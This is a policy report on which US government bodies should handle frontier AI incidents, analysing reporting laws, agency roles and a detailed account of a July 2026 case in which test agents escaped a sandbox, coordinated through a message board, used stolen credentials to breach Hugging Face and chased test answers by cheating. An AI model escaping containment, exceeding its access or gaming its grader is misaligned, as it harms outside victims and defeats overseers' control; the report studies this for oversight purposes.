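# Which US government bodies should respond when a frontier AI system causes an incident

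## What a frontier AI incident is and what a government response involves

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems of its time causes harm, helps someone cause it, or suffers an attack or failure that hurts others. The system might break into a company's network, move money without being told to, or stop working while a hospital depends on it. The government then has to take the report, get help to the victims, make sure the system stops, look for any offender and find out what went wrong. US federal agencies have long done this work after cyberattacks and plane crashes. An AI incident fits neither pattern well, because the system may have acted on its own, been used by an attacker or been stolen, and at the start nobody may know which.

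In this report, a frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, together with the software and tools it uses to act. The definition includes tools because a model with a browser, a command line and a set of passwords can do harm directly, rather than only through people who read its text. The developer is the company that trains and runs the system. The affected party is the person or organisation harmed, other than the developer.

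Recent federal documents refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change, which was made by an executive order of 29 September. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. "SI" in an agency's guidance therefore means AI, whether or not the system outperforms people.

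### Kinds of incident

In an AI-caused incident, the AI system's own action or failure causes harm or a breach that no person directed. For example, a developer might give an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) a hacking exercise in a closed test environment, and the agent might escape into another company's servers. In an AI-enabled incident, a person uses an AI system to do harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a talk for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, gives the example of a state that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider. Real cases, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can take longer to classify.

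This difference affects who should respond. Police and intelligence services know how to look for the offender behind an AI-enabled incident. But an AI-caused incident may have no suspect, and the developer, which holds most of the evidence, may well be at fault.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has the most exact official test for telling control incidents from AI-enabled ones. Its term "control incident" covers cases where an agent breaks or weakens the limits its operator has set, through serious behaviour that was "uninstructed". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, a trick known as prompt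 injection, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so by this test the event is AI-enabled.

The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an escaped agent compromises an outside network. But an agent that operates physical machinery without authority or makes unapproved payments may cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident, and rules written for cyberattacks may not cover that case.

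A control incident also differs from an AI-caused incident in that it need not affect anyone outside the developer. An agent that escapes its limits counts even if it does no damage, while a chatbot that invents a drug dose may cause harm without breaking any control. The most serious control incidents are what Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results.

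Model theft and the failure of an AI service that others depend on are borderline kinds of incident that should also be included. When someone steals a model, the system has done nothing and the developer is the first victim. Raunak and Cihon class this as an attack on AI. But the thief may later use the copy against others, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards, so the theft can be the start of an AI-enabled incident that has not yet affected anyone else. A service failure may be only an outage, with no intruder or misbehaviour by the model, and it harms whoever built a dispatch desk or a payment system on top of the model.

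Responders usually have to act before they can classify an incident. On 13 November 2026 a reported telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States. When a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, whether the cause might be AI, he answered that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). If the choice of lead agency had depended on whether AI was the cause, no agency would have been in charge that afternoon.

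People disagree about how broadly to define an incident. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a talk for IQT (In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies), counts any undesirable or unexpected AI behaviour that directly or indirectly causes immediate or potential harm. Under that definition, a national response office would have to handle an overwhelming number of trivial cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that too narrow a definition misses real threats, too broad a one creates needless work, and too complicated a one takes time to apply while the harm continues. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), it proposes that developers write a national security case before they deploy a system, then report any event that weakens a claim in it. This ties the definition to each system's actual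 dangers, but it also lets developers set the standard for what counts as an incident, and it works badly for dangers that nobody thought to make a claim about.

### The tasks of a response

A government response breaks down into eight tasks.

1. Receive the report. The developer, the affected party or a bystander tells a designated office what has happened. *A proposal for an incident regime* would give developers at most 24 hours from discovery.
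2. Judge severity. The office decides whether the event calls for a national response or a phone call. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to set up severity scoring, but list severity scores among the areas for future work.
3. Name a lead. One agency coordinates the rest. For significant cyber incidents a presidential directive of 2016, PPD-41, makes the choice in advance.
4. Help the affected party. Technicians close the hole, restore systems and establish what the intruder reached. The administration's AI Action Plan, its national strategy of July 2025, mentions "fly-away kits" for response teams, meaning equipment they can carry to the site.
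5. Contain the system. Someone stops the agent, cuts off its access or withdraws the model.
6. Investigate any crime. Investigators identify a suspect and preserve evidence that will stand up in court.
7. Investigate the cause. Engineers and analysts reconstruct why the event happened, so as to prevent the next one.
8. Publish and follow up. The government releases what it can, warns other developers with the same weakness and checks whether anyone has fixed it. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has called for a standing mechanism for such reviews.

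The tasks overlap in time. Containment cannot wait until the cause is known because, as Brennen notes, it can take weeks to understand why a complicated AI system went wrong. She recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with the system in the meantime. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in an abstract printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, lists some difficult options: killing an agent in the middle of its work, rolling back to an earlier model version, and isolating a knowledge base while other systems still depend on it. Each may affect people or organizations that the incident itself had not. In the same collection, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues that containment has to act on what an agent has authority to do, whereas older plans cut off a segment of the network. An agent with valid passwords to a dozen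 services can keep using them after one machine is disconnected.

Most policy attention goes to the first task, reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a talk by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, treats reporting and response as separate tools. A report goes one way, from company to authority, some time after the event, while a response happens in real time and requires communication in several directions. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond, and this warning is sound even though the industry has an interest in lighter duties. The Forum also objects to deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This objection conflicts with the 24-hour rule less than it appears to, because a company can send a first notice covering only what has happened and whom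 to call within a day, and send the analysis later.

### Why one body rarely suits all eight

Suppose an engineer at the developer switched off a monitor the night before an AI agent escaped. An investigator looking for the cause needs to know this at once, along with why it seemed reasonable and who else does the same. A prosecutor might use the admission as evidence. If the investigator and the prosecutor work for the same agency, or the investigator passes everything to the prosecutor, a sensible lawyer will tell the engineer to say nothing, and no one outside the company will learn from what the engineer did.

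Product liability adds to the pressure from criminal liability. McGregor (2026), who runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that records of accidents and malfunctions serve as both safety data and product-liability evidence. Companies need the records to improve their products but have reason to fear them in court. Aviation has a partial solution. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon University, describes its options for confidential reports with identifying details removed, and recommends a similar channel for AI so that engineers can describe failures without fear of reprisal. Turri also wants a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that someone can investigate. These two proposals are in tension, because there are so few frontier developers that removing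 a company's name from a report may do little to hide its identity.

Proposals to borrow from aviation predate today's AI systems. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* records a 2021 workshop at Harvard that studied the idea of a cyber investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates plane crashes.

Other response tasks also conflict. Brennen lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among the matters an incident policy must settle, meaning whether to watch the activity to learn who is behind it or stop it immediately. Criminal and intelligence investigators will often want to watch, while the affected party wants the activity to end. An intelligence agency may know the most about a foreign attacker but be the least able to publish what it knows. These conflicts don't prove that every task needs its own agency. Separate bodies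 ask an overstretched developer for the same logs repeatedly and lose hours agreeing on who goes first. But whoever combines the tasks has to specify which takes priority when they conflict.

### Lead agency, regulator, investigator

Arguments about who should be "in charge" often confuse the roles of lead agency, regulator and investigator. A lead agency is named in advance to coordinate one part of the federal response. It calls meetings, keeps agencies informed and identifies tasks nobody is doing, but the role gives it no command over other agencies and no added power over the developer. A regulator can make binding rules for developers, demand compliance and punish breaches, within limits set by law. An investigator establishes facts, either for a prosecution or to find a cause, and one looking for a cause may have no power to order changes. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration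 regulates, while the NTSB investigates and makes recommendations. Naming a lead agency for AI incidents would therefore not settle who may order a model offline, and creating a regulator would not by itself provide anyone to help a breached company at any hour.

Five federal bodies come up again and again in this field:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes, including computer intrusions.
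- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian agencies to protect and repair their systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's national security systems.
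- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, and its director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The October guidance carries the name of a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is evidently a new name for CAISI. The focus areas that NIST (2026) set out for the unit in March included secure deployment, protection of US AI from adversaries and competition with China. They did not include incident response, though CAISI was by then preparing a workshop on the subject.

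### The NIST workshop of May 2026

That workshop took place on 14 May 2026 and drew more than 400 people. The AI Action Plan had directed NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop by proposing two categories of incident. In the first, "AI under attack", someone targets the AI, for example by poisoning its training data, stealing the model or compromising the cloud it runs on. The working definition of this category came from a CISA playbook and covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and whatever depends on it. In the second, "AI-induced incidents", the development, use or malfunction of AI causes harm.

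The second category includes both AI-enabled and AI-caused incidents, so it groups help with a bioweapon with hallucinations and operational failures in critical infrastructure. This is workable for a standards body organizing its guidance, but too coarse for deciding which agency should respond, since the bioweapon case needs criminal investigators and the infrastructure failure may not. The October guidance separates the two kinds of incident by whether anyone instructed the agent, a distinction missing from the May categories.

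Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, showed that the first category leaves out much of AI's role in incidents. AI can be the victim, a deceiver that writes better phishing messages, or a force-multiplier that carries out a whole attack campaign. The deceiver role falls outside the definition shared with CISA. Nelson also asked what guidance suits a defender who uses no AI but faces an attacker who does.

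Raunak and Cihon asked practitioners whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents are really any different. The guidance was SP 800-61, NIST's general manual on cyber incidents, which NIST (2025) had revised only a year before. The practitioners disagreed. In NIST's abstracts, Saul holds that AI incidents need no new discipline, only the familiar planning cycle with new assets in it. Lambros also keeps the cycle but finds a gap in every phase; investigations, for example, fail unless someone has already captured the conditions for reproducing the agent's behaviour. James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike goes further and says that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived and often keeps no logs. CISA's existing teams need training if Saul is right, but they may arrive to find nothing to examine if Perry is right.

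The question of who is responsible also stayed open. McGregor observed that AI "has no administrative boundaries" and counted roughly 23 entities in incident reporting alone, besides others for vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and consumer products. An afternoon panel discussed roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI agents", but the speakers and panellists NIST listed came from its own staff, companies, research groups and Japan's AI Safety Institute. None came from the FBI, CISA or the NSA. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the published findings. It lists future work that includes a revised SP 800-61, resources for model developers, evidence collection, information sharing, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, but it does not mention how federal agencies should divide the work.

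## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without any person directing them to. That makes the breach an AI-caused incident, and it would count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident under the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October. But nobody, including OpenAI, knew this for nine days after the break-in began.

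Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, but Hugging Face and Reuters, working from other sources, date the main events to nearly the same days.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI switched off the safeguards used in its public products to see the most the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers without open internet access, though they could fetch software packages through an internal server. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers with safeguards. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

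The trouble began in May, during training, when agents started leaving notes for one another on the package server, at first to ask for a missing file. By 26 May, some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the news does not seem to have spread widely. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a security incident in July were unaware of the message board and of what it meant.

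On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server. On 5 July responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of the server, so they shut it down, rebuilt it and fixed the vulnerability. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access again.

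As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had by then told only one outsider, JFrog, which makes the server software. It told JFrog about a software flaw but not about what the agents had been doing. A duty to report only after an outsider suffered harm would not have changed this, since no outsider had yet reported any harm. Under the October guidance, though, the events of 26 May would probably have counted as a control incident.

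### The break-in and the two disclosures

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, collected credentials for several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board and some 700 joined the attack, according to Casar (2026), a letter by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, summarising the published investigations.

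The agents were looking for answers to their test, ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grading program would also check how they had got it. The program did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

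In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. One of the four served as a relay and staging point for the attack.

Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said it ended on 13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), so staff must have noticed it by then, though the company has given no exact time. The company told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agents, but suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards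 someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The breach looked AI-enabled. Investigators who accepted Hugging Face's report would have searched for a person or group with a motive, but no such person or group existed.

Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face could do this because hosting AI models is its business, but a hospital or a water utility probably couldn't and would need outside help.

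On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the package server. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, during which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. From that match and other traces Hugging Face had found, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

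OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, crediting its security team with discovering the activity internally but not mentioning how late the discovery came. Reuters reported the delay four days later. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but declined to name any. The company confirmed the delay in its August report, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed the delay among the main findings.

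Containment took longer than disclosure. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work on the prototype's model family by 23 July, and it stopped the prototype's training and use on 25 July. It then found one more version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. Nothing public suggests that a government body ordered or checked any of these steps.

### How long each step took

| Date (2026) | Days from the break-in | Who learned what | Public body on record |
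|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 46 before | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving notes and reaching the internet | None |
| 27 June | 14 before | OpenAI's on-call staff trace an alert to the evaluation | None |
| 5 July | 6 before | OpenAI's responders find the package server compromised | None |
| 11 July | 0 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently unnoticed | None |
| By 13 July | About 2 | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion | None by a known date |
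| 16 July | 5 | The public learns of the breach, but not its source | Law enforcement has a report from Hugging Face |
| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI receives the alert that leads to the discovery | No new step known |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face | No new step known |
| 21 July | 10 | The public learns that OpenAI's models did it | The White House science adviser receives a briefing at about this time |

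OpenAI moved fast once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face about a day after the 19 July alert and the public a day after that. For Apollo Research's proposed 24-hour deadline, the definition of discovery matters far more in this case than the number of hours. The deadline would have changed little if discovery means 19 or 20 July, but if it means 27 June, the government would have heard two weeks before the break-in.

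The table also shows how little Hugging Face could rely on OpenAI to warn it. If Hugging Face had waited for OpenAI's call, it would have learned of the intrusion a week after the agents had left. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but people also received the June alert and let the evaluation run.

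### What public bodies did

Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. This fits the company's statement that it had reported the breach. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. A criminal case is conceivable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime" (Blumenthal, 2026), though he did not suggest who the defendant would be.

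In the week of the announcement, an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. It is unclear who briefed him or whether he asked any agency to act.

Less is known about CISA and CAISI. It is not established whether either received a report from OpenAI or Hugging Face, offered help or examined the models. Two senior officials spoke in early August at the Black Hat security conference, where the breach was on many people's minds. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a flexible network of contacts between industry and government should adapt when a breach happens, and that regulation would be obsolete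 within 48 hours. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promoted Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software weaknesses found by AI. In that account, neither man described any federal response to the Hugging Face breach. Agencies often help companies without announcing it, so the officials' silence is weak evidence that the agencies did nothing.

In a letter of 10 August (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), 29 House members asked OpenAI whether it had reported the newly found software flaws to CISA, and whether it had shared anything about the incident with law enforcement or other agencies. OpenAI replied on 31 August, but by Casar's reading the reply named no agency. A company spokesperson had said in August that OpenAI would give its technical report to "relevant government authorities" but did not say which ones, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI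 After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI may not have known which federal agencies to tell that its models had broken into another firm.

Congress's own involvement grew slowly, and mostly by letter:

- On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published.
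- The same day, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation. Dozens of public interest groups and academics backed it, FedScoop reported.
- The 29 House members called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. They also asked for the incident logs, which OpenAI did not release.
- In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management that he chairs. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and set 1 October as the deadline for 16 questions and a wide range of documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

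The states acted more forcefully. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that in early August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. In their letter, they argued that the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena. This appears to be the first step on record that legally obliged OpenAI to hand over information, though it came from a state official whose job is to enforce the law rather than to find out why the sandbox failed.

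OpenAI largely ran the inquiry into the cause. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. The two groups published 91 pages of analysis, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. Fortune reported that they could examine only 7 to 13 July, while Casar gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, they could not study the first escapes in May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to Axios, Hawley complained that OpenAI had also redacted important details from its own report. An outside body with a legal right to the logs could have chosen which dates to examine.

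### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models breached other organisations' systems during security tests. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Rep. Casar's office (2026) judged that neither Anthropic's reply nor OpenAI's was transparent enough.

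In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that, in its own tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. According to the 10 August letter from Rep. Casar's office, Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported a separate case in which models that had been told they had no internet access got online, partly because the test was misconfigured.

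The German case is less clear. According to Blumenthal, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to exchange messages. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access, which would mean that it did not mention the site when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But an agent's description of itself is weak evidence of its origin, and Blumenthal was asking OpenAI for an explanation, not reporting one.

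In all these cases the agents came from a developer's own systems or from a test of its models, and the people they affected, or could have affected, were outsiders. The model that did the most at Hugging Face was unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran there in a form that customers could not buy. Checks that apply only when a company releases a model could have missed both. An outsider who sees an attack doesn't know whose system is behind it, and the developer may notice a test misbehaving but not realize that it has a victim. In July the two companies had to connect the attack to the test themselves, by comparing stolen credentials.

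## Which bodies receive the first report

No federal law on AI incidents required OpenAI to report the July breach to anyone. Some weeks later, Axios reported in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* that Congress had still not defined an AI incident or decided how companies should report one. Today's reporting duties come from three states, the European Union and a federal cyber law whose deadlines have not yet taken effect. Companies can also report voluntarily, but most of the channels for doing so are new or still being planned.

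| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
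| CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law; final rule pending | Critical infrastructure organisations that the rule covers | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |
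| October guidance, voluntary | Organisations that train or test AI agents | A control incident or near-miss | None binding | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Emil Michael's reporting system, planned | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | "Immediately" | Federal officials |
| SAFE exchange, an industry draft | Any organisation that takes part | An AI security incident or near-miss | None binding | A neutral industry body |
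| Frontier Model Forum sharing, voluntary | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Continuous exchange | Other members |

### The state laws

Illinois has a third state law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary written within days of OpenAI's disclosure, note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

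1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

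Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt. If a thief copies a frontier model and spends a month preparing to use it, the developer does not have to report anything during that month. Arnold and Llerena would make theft and loss of control reportable even without harm.

Developers file short reports under SB 53, giving the date, why the event qualifies, a brief plain description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. California's emergency office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 does not let the office demand logs or order a developer to stop anything. If a large developer fails to report, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

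SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports. An affected party could use this route, though on 16 July Hugging Face would not have known whose model to report.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits on what states may share. Some of the laws restrict sharing developers' assessments of their internal AI use, which may be the best evidence of a national security problem. In their example, this information stays with an Illinois agency that can do little with it.

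### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three categories because nobody was injured in the July breach and the known damage was far below $1 billion. They divide the fourth category into three elements and conclude that the breach may meet one or more but less clearly meets all three. OpenAI's August technical report, which they did not yet have, is relevant to two of these elements.

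Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they also say the agents may have simply used every means available, and that nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide anything. In the August report, some agents kept working after cheating because they expected a check on their method, so they seem to have wanted a cheated answer to look honest.

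However, the definition requires the model to use deception to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents left the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. They did deceive Hugging Face by using stolen passwords there, but Hugging Face was not their developer. OpenAI could also argue that a grading program is neither a control nor a monitor. On a narrow reading, the breach does not meet this requirement.

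The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. ExploitGym was meant to bring out hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and they know of nothing in its design that anticipated an attack on a real company. OpenAI's best reply would be that it built a test of finding and using security weaknesses, switched off the safeguards and got the behaviour it was testing for. That reply is weak for the attack on Hugging Face, which was never one of the targets, and it fails for the May escapes, which happened in training rather than in an evaluation.

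Arnold and Llerena find "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. They argue that greater hacking ability raises the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and that a breach with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury. SB 53's own definition of catastrophic risk supports a good case against them. It lists the kinds of conduct through which a model might cause the deaths or damage, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. Besides the agents' ability, the breach showed that a leading developer could miss such an attack for nine days. Still, the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase, and someone would have to explain how this breach makes a billion-dollar one more likely.

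The case for a duty to report is therefore somewhat stronger on risk than Arnold and Llerena allow, but weaker on deception. A company lawyer could still have advised in good faith that no report was due. They object more broadly, and convincingly, that a developer has to resolve contested questions about deception and future risk before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help the authorities answer such questions.

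Even if SB 53 had clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, its 15-day deadline would have allowed a long delay. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If they had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. New York's RAISE Act, with its 72-hour deadline, would have required a report by 30 June if counted from the same alert, but it was not yet in force.

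### Cyber reports to CISA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) makes the organisation that suffers an incident responsible for reporting it. A power company would have to report a break-in whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that nobody had instructed. It would have 72 hours to do so from when it reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred. This rule is much easier to apply than the fourth state category because the company doesn't have to judge the intruder's motives or predict future catastrophes.

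The duty has not started. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

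The rule's final text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how many companies it covers. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists the main points of dispute, including which organisations and incidents the rule covers, what records companies must keep and how far it duplicates other reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

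Once the duty applies, CISA can warn other likely targets, share reports with other agencies and subpoena an organisation it believes has failed to report. CIRCIA also stops litigants from using the report itself as evidence, a protection SB 53 does not offer.

The rule might have produced an early warning in July if it had been in force and had covered OpenAI. OpenAI found the compromised package server on 5 July, so a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. But OpenAI could have argued that its own agents on its own machines were not intruders.

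CISA's reporting form, which it revised in November, also reflects older kinds of attack. According to Mascellino, it includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A victim of the July breach could have ticked "hacking techniques", but CISA could not have learned from that answer whether a person was behind the breach.

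### The European duty

The EU AI Act covers harm well short of catastrophe. A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Signatories also agree to report much more than California requires, including the chain of events, the victims and eventually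 the root cause. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

It is doubtful whether the July breach met the Act's definition. The agents took code and credentials, which may not amount to serious harm to property, though a leak of personal data could fall under the fundamental rights category. The duty may also not cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models already placed on the European market.

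If the duty did apply to an American developer, a European regulator might receive a fuller account of the incident than any US agency. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they urge the United States to use this provision.

### Voluntary and planned channels

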